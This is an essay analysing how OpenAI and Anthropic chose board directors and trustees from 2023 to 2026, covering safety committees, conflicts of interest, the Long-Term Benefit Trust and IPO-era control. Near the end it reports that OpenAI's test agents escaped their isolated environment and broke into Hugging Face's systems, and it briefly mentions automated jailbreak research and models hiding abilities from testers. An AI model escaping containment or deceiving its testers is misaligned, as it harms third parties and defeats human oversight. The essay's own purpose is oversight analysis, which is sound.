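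Taylor and Summers may well have been right that Altman was candid with them. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that a chief executive tells a friendly board more, and Altman had good reason to be candid after his previous board accused him of a lack of candour. But directors mostly can't notice what a chief executive leaves out, so Taylor and Summers's statement would be stronger if they had said how they checked.

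Governance experts also pressed the directors to show support. Lenkov, who had asked for more voices to reduce groupthink, told them to present a united front and "communicate their unequivocal support for Sam Altman" to reassure employees. This was reasonable advice after such a week, but a director who followed it would be in an awkward position if she had to vote against him a year later.

### A general on the safety committee

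OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone in June 2024 drew the loudest reaction. He had led US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013, wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). He thought OpenAI could have only one reason to put a former NSA director on its board, and that the reason was not cybersecurity.

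OpenAI appointed the general soon after it dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on keeping future AI systems under human control and had lost several members. OpenAI was also working with the US military on cybersecurity. The Decoder's *OpenAI appoints former NSA director to board of directors as cybersecurity expert* mentions both developments. The timing made the appointment harder to defend, because anyone who already thought OpenAI was losing interest in safety could take it as further evidence.

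Snowden's complaint differed from the safety researchers'. He was worried about surveillance, and about whose interests a former intelligence chief would serve. OpenAI has users all over the world and a mission that refers to all of humanity, whereas Nakasone had spent his career defending one country. That does not make him an agent of his old employer, and no evidence has appeared that he acted as one. He had also spent decades in uniform putting a public purpose ahead of private gain. But that purpose was American security, which could conflict with OpenAI's mission, for instance if the government wanted a model that other countries had good reason to fear.

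People concerned with AI risk were more likely to ask whether the general had the right expertise. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it said the choice reflected a commitment to "safety and security" and put him on its Safety and Security Committee. It mentioned the need to protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtained them could use them to run a copy of the model.

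Security is part of safety, because a hostile government could steal the weights of a dangerous model that OpenAI had refused to release. Few people know more than Nakasone about how such thefts happen, and ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board* quoted OpenAI's hope that he would help guard against "increasingly sophisticated bad actors".

But security protects a model from outsiders, and much of AI safety concerns how the model behaves when nobody has stolen it. A cyber commander has no special insight into whether a system is hiding an ability from its testers, or whether a week of testing was enough. This becomes a problem if a board counts a security expert as its safety expert and stops looking for someone who does. OpenAI could have been accused of this until August 2024. When it formed the committee in May, the members were Taylor, D'Angelo,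 Seligman, Altman and five employees, so all the committee's specialist knowledge of AI safety came from people who worked for Altman.

### Kolter, the exception

Zico Kolter's appointment in August 2024 is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than business and government figures. OpenAI introduced him as a researcher who works mostly on AI safety, alignment and robustness. He had developed early methods for building models whose output provably stays the same under small changes to the input. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could find ways around the safeguards of large language models.

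This last piece of work is especially relevant to a director. It showed that a computer can generate attacks on chatbots' safeguards, and Kolter published it even though companies that sell chatbots would not welcome the finding. He also knew how weak the usual tests could be. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) quotes him saying that bigger systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety".

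Kolter meets Zvi's request for a technical expert besides Altman. It is much less clear that he meets the request for an advocate on existential risk. He had apparently not signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and his published work dealt mainly with robustness and attacks on models. That work earned him academic credit, so it shows competence and interest more than willingness to make sacrifices. He was also chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up specializing in AI safety and security, and a selector checking his formal independence should have asked whether OpenAI was, or might become, a customer.

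The committee he now chairs has twice formally requested delays to a release. This gives some support to sceptics of testing for commitment, since OpenAI picked an expert, apparently for his competence, and he used his powers. But one case cannot show that competence is usually enough. The board also gave him a committee whose job was to question releases, and an equally knowledgeable director without that role might have questioned them less.

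After Kolter, OpenAI again chose a director from business, appointing Adebayo Ogunlesi in January 2025. He had founded Global Infrastructure Partners and become a senior managing director at BlackRock, the asset manager that bought it. OpenAI needed a lot of money for data centres, and NBC Miami connected his appointment to the company's move towards a for-profit structure. An infrastructure investor could also gain from a data centre boom, so the old rule, which counted only financial stakes in OpenAI, would again have missed a relevant interest.

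OpenAI said Ogunlesi would complement the board's existing depth in AI safety and several other fields. By then Kolter was the only one of the ten directors whom OpenAI had presented as a specialist in AI model safety. A board can rely on a single expert if the other directors trust him, but it loses that expert check if he leaves, makes a mistake or has a conflict of interest.

### Summers resigns

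Summers left the board in November 2025, after the publication of his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In texts from 2023 reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called Summers too risky because of his temperament. Nothing in the messages suggests that Smith had Epstein in mind.

Checking a candidate's stature mostly means checking what other people already think of them. A selector can confirm the offices someone has held, look for convictions and lawsuits, and ask whether officials and investors will take the person's calls. Summers was outstanding by these measures. Bank supervisors in Europe would probably have approved him too, because writing to a disgraced acquaintance is not an offence.

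Private conduct is harder to check, but newspapers had reported some of Summers's dealings with Epstein before OpenAI appointed him. The people choosing directors in November 2023 either missed the reports or decided that they did not matter much. They had a few days to choose, and the company seemed about to collapse. That pressure explains the choice, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving it unexamined for the next two years.

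A test of commitment to the mission would not have caught this either. Summers could have given thoughtful answers about AI risk, or even made sacrifices to reduce it, and still have written the same letters. Speaking at length to his former colleagues, including some who had fallen out with him, might have helped. If a lab allowed enough time, it could use the same conversations to learn whether a candidate has ever opposed anyone powerful.

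Another weakness of stature is that it depends on other people's opinion and can be lost in a week. Kolter would still understand robustness after a scandal, just as Summers still understood economics after his. But Summers lost the confidence he had inspired, which was part of why OpenAI chose him.

The loss also affected his earlier work with Taylor, overseeing the WilmerHale review and recommending that Altman stay. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders had accepted its conclusions partly because of the reputations of the two directors who commissioned it. His letters to Epstein have no bearing on the evidence about Altman, and the directors' judgement may have been sound.

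## How Anthropic's trust has chosen directors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI before its 2023 crisis, designed a different way to fill a board. They wrote no test for directors and instead gave a few trustees the power to elect most of the board. They looked for trustees who understood the risks of AI and made sure those trustees had no financial stake in the company. Trustees who care about the mission should notice whether a candidate does too.

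### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Anthropic said it spent a year searching and interviewing to find people with thoughtfulness, strong character and "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI". The trustees now choose new trustees in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms but can stay on. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served since the start.

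The trustees' Class T stock gives them the right to elect and remove directors. This right grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. It covered one of five seats in late 2023 and now covers four of seven. Anthropic phased it in because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure and thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy.

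The trustees are supposed to focus on extreme events, not ordinary business decisions. Anthropic gave the example of making sure its leaders have an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that means not being first to market.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A spokesperson confirmed this to TheWrap in December 2023 for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the 2026 prospectus the same way. The board can dismiss him, so trustees who lost confidence in Amodei would have to persuade their four directors to act, or replace them with people who would.

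That is slower than what OpenAI's directors did in November 2023, and it gives more people a chance to object. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Hadfield's view is more convincing, because no class of stock prevents employees from threatening to leave.

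### From AI risk to economics and physics

The first trustees were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, who ran the effective altruist organization Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. TheWrap linked at least two of them, Christiano and Robinson, to effective altruism.

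The table covers the four trustees who joined later. Anthropic routinely mentions its mission and the trustees' lack of a financial stake, so the last column includes only remarks by or about the individual trustee.

| Trustee | Joined | Background | Qualities named | Safety, mission or independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Fontaine | 2025 | Head of a security think tank | National security and foreign policy experience | AI's effect on global security |
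| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 21 January 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice | Law, governance, international affairs | Co-led a state working group on frontier AI |
| Ben Bernanke | 9 July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Economic judgement | Hopes AI's benefits will far outweigh its risks |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist | Rigour, leading large scientific projects | Follows evidence against prevailing opinion |

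Bahl and Robinson left the trust in January 2026, and Cuéllar left in August. Matheny and Christiano have also left. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs as the current trustees, with one seat empty.

Anthropic's S-1 describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three fields well, but none has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs comes closest, since he uses AI in his own research and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when a model can answer the same question differently each time. That work is very different from judging whether a model might deceive its testers.

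Stubbs is still an interesting choice because his record shows independence of mind, which selectors rarely find on paper. His team found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which few physicists expected, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised him for following data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". No other appointment in this period came with as clear a mention of this quality. A record of disagreeing with other astronomers is better evidence of it than a good interview, though opposing a chief executive is a different matter.

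Cuéllar's departure is harder to reconcile with the trust's design. Less than seven months after joining the trust, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Trustees have no stake in Anthropic so that they can judge it from outside, but a trustee who might want a job there has an interest that a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal. No evidence has appeared that the prospect of a job influenced him, and his experience suits the post. Anthropic could avoid the question in future by making trustees wait a year or two before joining the staff.

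### Four directors from business and government

The trustees elected their first director, Jay Kreps, on 29 May 2024, the date given in Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* (2024), and later elected three more. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority of the board, so the trust must also have chosen Liddell.

| Director | Announced | Background | Qualities named | Safety, mission or independence |
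|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Chief executive of Confluent, a data company | Building technology companies, data infrastructure | Praised Anthropic's safety research |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Leadership, philanthropy | "Commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges" |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and White House official | Technology, public service, governance, judgement | Said governance matters as much as technology |
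| Vas Narasimhan | 2026 | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Bringing medicines to patients in a regulated industry | Safe release of new technology, balance between mission and stockholders |

These directors resemble the executives and officials whom OpenAI chose after its crisis. None is an AI safety researcher, whereas OpenAI appointed one, Zico Kolter. The table also has no information on whether these directors are ready to oppose management.

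Anthropic valued Kreps partly for what he could do for sales. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* linked his knowledge of data systems to building products for its "growing base of enterprise customers". When he joined, Luke Muehlhauser left the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser was not a trust appointee, but the board lost a director from a foundation concerned with AI risk as it gained one from enterprise software.

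Hastings has the best claim to have passed some test of commitment. Shah cited his commitment to addressing AI's effects on society as one reason for choosing him, and his donations offer some support. According to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), he had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity, and had given hundreds of millions to charter schools. But the Bowdoin gift was small for a billionaire, and the programme studies work, relationships and education, not the chance that AI escapes human control. His giving shows an interest in the subject, but not whether he would vote to hold back a profitable model.

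Narasimhan's career may be more relevant to that vote than it appears. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies regularly abandon products after years of work because a trial shows harm. An executive from that industry knows what a company loses by stopping and has probably seen colleagues argue against doing so. But he is used to a regulator making the final decision, and Anthropic has no equivalent.

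### Whether committed trustees choose committed directors

The 2023 trustees are the fairest test because Anthropic had screened them for their understanding of AI risk. When Bahl and Robinson left, Shah credited them with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. So the original trustees began the shift to appointing executives, before Bernanke or Stubbs had a vote.

One possible reason is that the trustees were thinking about the board as a whole. It already included Daniela and Dario Amodei, who had both left OpenAI to start a company more concerned with safety, and Dario had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME. The board had people who worried about AI but lacked people who had run a large company.

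The Amodeis are also the managers whom the other directors oversee. If Liddell and Narasimhan want to know whether a model is dangerous, the directors best able to tell them are the ones who built it. OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee had the same weakness. Anthropic's directors can ask outside experts or the trustees, but the trust lost the trustee most able to answer when Christiano left.

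The trustees may also understand their job differently from people who want directors tested for commitment to the mission. When Narasimhan joined, Shah said the trust's role is to appoint directors who will make sure Anthropic "responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its public benefit mission". Trustees who want that balance would reasonably pick an experienced executive with a public-spirited record. If they wanted a director who would put the mission first even when it costs the company money, they would ask different questions and might reject the same person.

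Anthropic's executives may also influence who gets chosen. The company consults with the trustees about new trustees, and Fontaine said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the trust had persuaded him that Anthropic took the dangers seriously. It would be strange to join without meeting them. But if managers help choose the trustees, and the trustees choose the directors who supervise the managers, the trust is less independent of management than its lack of a financial stake suggests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the executives have ever blocked a candidate.

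The effect of vetting only the first trustees could fade over time, as an invented example shows. Suppose committed trustees choose a committed director or new trustee 80% of the time, and uncommitted trustees do so 30% of the time. If a share p of the trustees is committed, the expected share in the next group is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.5p. Starting from five committed trustees, the expected share falls to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and eventually approaches 60%.

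That final figure depends only on how well each group chooses the next, not on the starting group. If committed trustees chose committed successors 90% of the time, the committed share would settle at 75%. Anthropic could therefore gain more from giving the trustees a good selection method than from another careful search for founding members.

A majority of four out of seven is thin. If the two Amodeis and the investor on the board, Yasmin Razavi, all sided with management, the trust's four directors would all have to vote together to outvote them. If each has an independent 80% chance of being committed to the mission, the chance that all four are is 41%. At 60% each, it is 13%. The other three directors might instead side with the trust's choices, and the trustees can replace a director who holds out. But replacing one takes time, and the trustees would first have to learn about the dispute.

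### The case for experience, and the safety committee

A company about to sell shares to the public needs directors who know how to run a public company. Liddell had helped to take General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026), and Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft to regulators less than four months after he joined. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A board that misjudged these commitments could destroy the company even if its models were safe.

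Supporters of the mission also have reason to want directors like Hastings and Liddell. Anthropic says its safety research depends on building the most advanced models, which commercial success largely pays for. And if the trust's directors ever had to remove a chief executive, people like these would probably prepare better than OpenAI's directors did, and investors would be more likely to listen to them.

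These are good reasons to have executives on the board, but weaker reasons to give executives and officials all four of the trust's seats. Two such directors could have provided much of the financial and managerial experience, leaving two seats for people who had studied AI risk or had opposed an employer over a principle.

The choice matters most on the board's safety and risk committee, whose current members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Both come from outside the company, and the trust chose them. That gives the committee a clear advantage over the one OpenAI formed in May 2024, which included Altman and five of his employees. Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI specialist, though. They can ask whether staff followed the testing procedure and who disagreed, but they would struggle to judge whether the tests were any good.

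Zvi makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description fits most of the later appointments. Bernanke and Cuéllar know a great deal about institutions under strain, which could be what Anthropic needs if its main problem is a dispute with a government or a shock to employment. That knowledge is less useful for spotting a flaw in a model that nobody else has noticed.

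### Whether the trust has real power

Some critics doubt that better trustees would help. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that stockholders can apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had never published enough detail for outsiders to know how. The trust is meant to act against people with enormous sums at stake, so a weakness in its terms could leave it with no practical power, even if nobody intended that.

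Anthropic itself disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains seats. Anthropic calls these provisions "failsafe" clauses and said it included them because nobody gets an experiment like this right the first time. That is a fair reason, but trustees who know that stockholders can rewrite their powers may avoid the confrontations the trust exists for.

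The S-1 described each class of stock, which addressed part of the complaint about secrecy, but it could not show how willing the trustees are to use their power. A spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust already elected one director, but Kreps did not join until the following May. That delay could reflect a careful search, and one director could not have controlled the board. Beyond appointments, the trustees do most of their work in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have changed any decisions or have never tried to.

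When Robinson left, he praised the company's leaders for their commitment to its mission. His praise is some evidence of that commitment, because he had watched them for more than two years. But he gave it in the company's own announcement, where a departing trustee would be unlikely to criticize them.

### The founders' vote

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, which counts on most matters put to stockholders and on the three board seats the trust does not control.

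The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the drafts that Anthropic filed for its listing and finds that the first left control with the trust and that a later one added the founders' Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. If they cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

In the filing, Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The claim has some merit. The founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI to start a company with uncertain prospects, have stayed together for more than five years, and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If a selector asked for a record of sacrifice, they could show more than any of the trust's four directors.

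The founders also have far more money at stake. Going by the share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder's holding is worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so each would keep roughly $4 billion after honouring the pledge. The pledge does not make them neutral, because someone who plans to give away $16 billion may want the share price to rise as much as someone who plans to spend it, and can feel more comfortable wanting that.

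The larger problem is that most people judge their own commitment generously. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company and sit on its board, which Daniela chairs. Anthropic has used an exemption for controlled companies to put her on the committee that handles nominations, work that Nasdaq normally reserves for independent directors. The trust may be able to elect its four directors without that committee, but a founder takes part in the rest of the process.

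The founders' votes could protect the trust as well as limit it. If their 50.1% counts towards the supermajority needed to change the trust, outside investors cannot reach that supermajority alone. But Zvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees have a special class of stock for certain votes, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

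On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is unusually direct, and the prospectus had already warned investors that the mission could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities. Zvi still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Amodei broke the promise, the trust's four directors would be the first people with the power to stop him.

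The trust will probably matter more once the founders leave. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if the group that controls the Class F share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share and the employees' special stock disappear. The board would then move to staggered three-year terms, and the trustees would have the most control over it. Of the five trustees Anthropic vetted in 2023, only Shah remains.

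## Legal duties, two bank chiefs and a safety researcher at OpenAI, 2025 to 2026

The month before Summers resigned, OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation. In December 2024 it had proposed leaving the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control over the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, pressed it to drop that plan, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Both offices then attached conditions, California in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) and Delaware in a formal statement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the statement's main terms.

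### What the attorneys general required of directors

The table lists the conditions that concern directors, all of them from California's memorandum.

| Condition | Who it applies to | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| On safety and security, consider only the mission, not stockholders' money or any other interest | Directors of OpenAI Group and members of the Safety and Security Committee | Conduct in office |
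| A majority must have no job at the company and no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement | Directors of OpenAI Group | Formal independence |
| Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominating committees | Directors of OpenAI Group | Formal independence |
| Within a year, one more director besides the safety committee's chair must sit only on the Foundation's board | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Formal independence |
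| Yearly training on the duties owed to each board | Directors who sit on both boards | Knowledge of the duty |

Delaware's press release doesn't mention the independent majority or the training, but Not For Private Gain cites paragraphs of the state's full statement that cover both.

None of these conditions tests a candidate's commitment to the mission, and OpenAI could meet them all without asking candidates about AI risk. The independence conditions concern jobs, relationships and interests, and the Group's board decides which of those matter. The Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors not to favour the Group.

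The attorneys general do not approve directors in advance either. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle step in if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, Group directors who undermined the mission. But by then those directors would already have been making decisions.

### Whether a duty can replace a test

People who think director vetting should test only competence and stature can argue that these conditions make a test of commitment unnecessary, because they bind even the directors whom a test would have misjudged. Lawyers can search minutes and emails for signs that directors weighed the share price against a safety objection, while no one can inspect what a director believes.

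The duty also helps directors who are not especially brave. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write both of Not For Private Gain's assessments, imagined directors telling managers that they were wearing their "nonprofit hat" and could not take orders. He was speaking on *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Directors could give the same answer to an investor who complains about a delayed release. In 2026 they can cite a clause to justify that answer, while the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had to rely on their own judgement.

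Whitmer said that if directors ignore the clause, the attorneys general could sue, and stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the Group could sue on the company's behalf.

However, the mission itself can give directors a reason to consider profit. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. It plans to spend heavily on curing diseases and on helping society cope with AI. A director barred from considering stockholders' profits could still sincerely believe that a successful release would let the Foundation cure more people. On a strict reading, the director may not consider the Foundation's gains either, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder. The text supports the strict reading, but Not For Private Gain still raises the concern that the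 tenfold target could bias the committee towards speed.

The duty's limits are also unclear, because it covers "safety and security" and OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase. Whitmer thinks the committee can arguably decide what falls within its remit. If so, the members' attitudes matter more, because a worried committee could claim authority over a training run that an indifferent one would not ask about. He also accepts that judges would find AI safety hard to assess before something had gone wrong, though he thinks Delaware's courts could do it.

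An invented example shows how much a duty could achieve. Suppose a committee of five receives test results with a hidden flaw, and each member has a 20% chance of spotting it. At least one member spots it 67% of the time, and must then persuade at least two of the other four to halt the release. Each of those four agrees 30% of the time without a binding duty and 60% of the time with one. Then suppose a director who knows and cares enough to spot such flaws 70% of the time replaces one member. The table gives the chance that the committee halts the release.

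| | No binding duty | Binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary members | 23% | 55% |
| Four ordinary members and one who looks hard | 31% | 72% |

Here the duty helps more than the extra director, which is the sceptics' strongest argument. But that result depends on assuming that a clause doubles people's readiness to halt a release. If the duty raised that readiness only from 30% to 40%, five ordinary members would succeed 35% of the time, barely more often than a committee with the extra director and no duty. Five ordinary members would also all miss the flaw a third of the time, however strong the duty.

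### What the safety committee has done with its powers

When the agreements took effect, Altman had left the Safety and Security Committee, and its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and Kolter receives everything that the Group's directors regularly see.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, which is the best evidence that it uses these powers. He also testified that nobody had pushed back. His testimony supports the argument from duty, because OpenAI had not presented any of the four as someone who would stand up to management.

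But nobody outside OpenAI knows when the delays happened. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, a year before the agreements, so the delays may have come before the new clause. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to matter much. A delay that management had opposed but failed to stop would be better evidence.

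The members do this work part-time. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists the people the Foundation had hired by March to run its finances, its operations, and its work on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. The Foundation was also looking for an executive director, and by September it still had no chief executive.

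The committee may have more help than outsiders can see, because the Group must provide staff and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them. But those staff would work for the company the committee oversees.

At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he may only have meant that the Foundation has no laboratory. Not For Private Gain took the answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation as a donor more than an overseer. If Taylor does understand his duty that way, a yearly training session will probably not change his view.

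In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee had been told by staff about earlier escapes, and whether it was involved in the decisions that led to the attack. Kolter had not commented publicly by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked about his views, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

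Kolter described delays to releases, but this failure happened during testing. The committee oversees development as well as release, so its members could have asked how staff kept the agents isolated. The duty to consider only the mission would not by itself have led them to ask.

Not For Private Gain also checked 20 of the conditions. It confirmed that OpenAI was meeting five and presumed it was meeting eight more. It marked three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independent majority. It called the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, so it is not neutral. Still, it had to rely on presumptions mainly because OpenAI has published little.

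### Two bank chiefs who are also customers

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced David Vélez and Robin Vince as new directors on both of its boards. It disclosed the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Vince runs Bank of New York Mellon (BNY).

The reported reasons for the two appointments concern finance. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, connects them to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing and its efforts to strengthen governance after Altman's dismissal. Vince was to chair the audit committee. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the two added "Wall Street pedigree" before a possible listing in 2027. The reports do not mention AI risk or any readiness to oppose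 the chief executive.

The two bank chiefs, Vélez and Vince, are sensible choices for the board of a company that will soon have to publish audited accounts. Bank chiefs are also used to supervisors who can restrict their business, and they think about fraud and hacking every day. If a model with dangerous hacking abilities escaped control, banks would be among the obvious targets, so both men have a practical reason to care about at least one kind of AI risk.

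Not For Private Gain objects that both men run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer usually wants the newest model soon and on good terms. That interest probably would not corrupt either man's judgement, since one delayed model matters little to a large bank, but it could make voting to halt a product awkward if his own staff were waiting for it.

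The appointments matter more for the independent majority. After July the Group's board had nine directors. Only Altman was an employee, so eight were independent if that just means not working there. But *Not For Private Gain* lists commercial ties for five of the eight. Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, D'Angelo's company Quora buys the models, Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund, and Vélez and Vince are customers. If those ties disqualify a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman were independent, three of the nine.

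The strict count was already short of a majority before July, at three of seven. Two new directors without such ties would have raised it to five of nine and met the strictest reading of the condition, but OpenAI chose two customers.

The Group's board has probably judged Vince independent, since only independent directors may sit on the audit committee he was to chair. Under the draft European bank rules, the head of a material customer would be presumed not to be independent. OpenAI's directors judge one another's independence, and several of them have ties of the same kind.

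### Why OpenAI chose Paul Christiano

Seven weeks later, on 9 September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He also attends meetings of the Group's board but cannot vote there. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. While there, he helped to develop a widely used way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He later founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and served for a time as an Anthropic trustee.

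The OpenAI Foundation called Christiano an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said he takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Taylor praised his technical judgement. OpenAI had not linked any of its ten board announcements between November 2023 and January 2025 to independence, so Christiano is apparently the first director it has introduced this way since the crisis.

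The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to find a second director who would stay off the Group's board, and OpenAI connected Christiano's appointment to those commitments. California's memorandum calls for a "current" director, which might literally mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware asks only for two directors who do not sit on the Group's board, and Christiano clearly meets that requirement.

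The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed someone, but it doesn't explain the choice of Christiano, since OpenAI could have moved one of its existing directors off the Group's board or found another executive. The summary of Whitmer's podcast interview had raised the possibility that the new director would be a "shill", but it is hard to call Christiano one.

Christiano is also better tested than most outside directors. OpenAI had watched him work for four years, and his concern about AI long predates the offer of a seat. Zvi writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano now describes nearly the same dangers as he might have described in 2016. He therefore probably didn't adopt the concern to win the seat. His public record of personal sacrifice is thinner. He left OpenAI in 2021, but nobody has described his departure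 as a protest.

Christiano's appointment is surprising after the deadlock of 2023, when Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked the safety experts whom other directors wanted. Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, had closer ties to that circle than most candidates. But his seat carried less power than one would have in 2023, because he joined ten other directors and has no vote on the board that runs the company.

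Christiano's other job raises a question of formal independence, because he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI said that in this role he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, since he could otherwise have helped the government judge models from OpenAI or its rivals. It also keeps an experienced evaluator from working on the government's tests.

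OpenAI did not announce a matching recusal, for instance when the Foundation discusses a government contract. It also did not say whether Christiano still owned OpenAI shares from his years as an employee. European bank supervisors would have asked about both the recusal and the shares.

### His reasons for joining

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He joined because he thought the risk would fall significantly if OpenAI "rises to the occasion". He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

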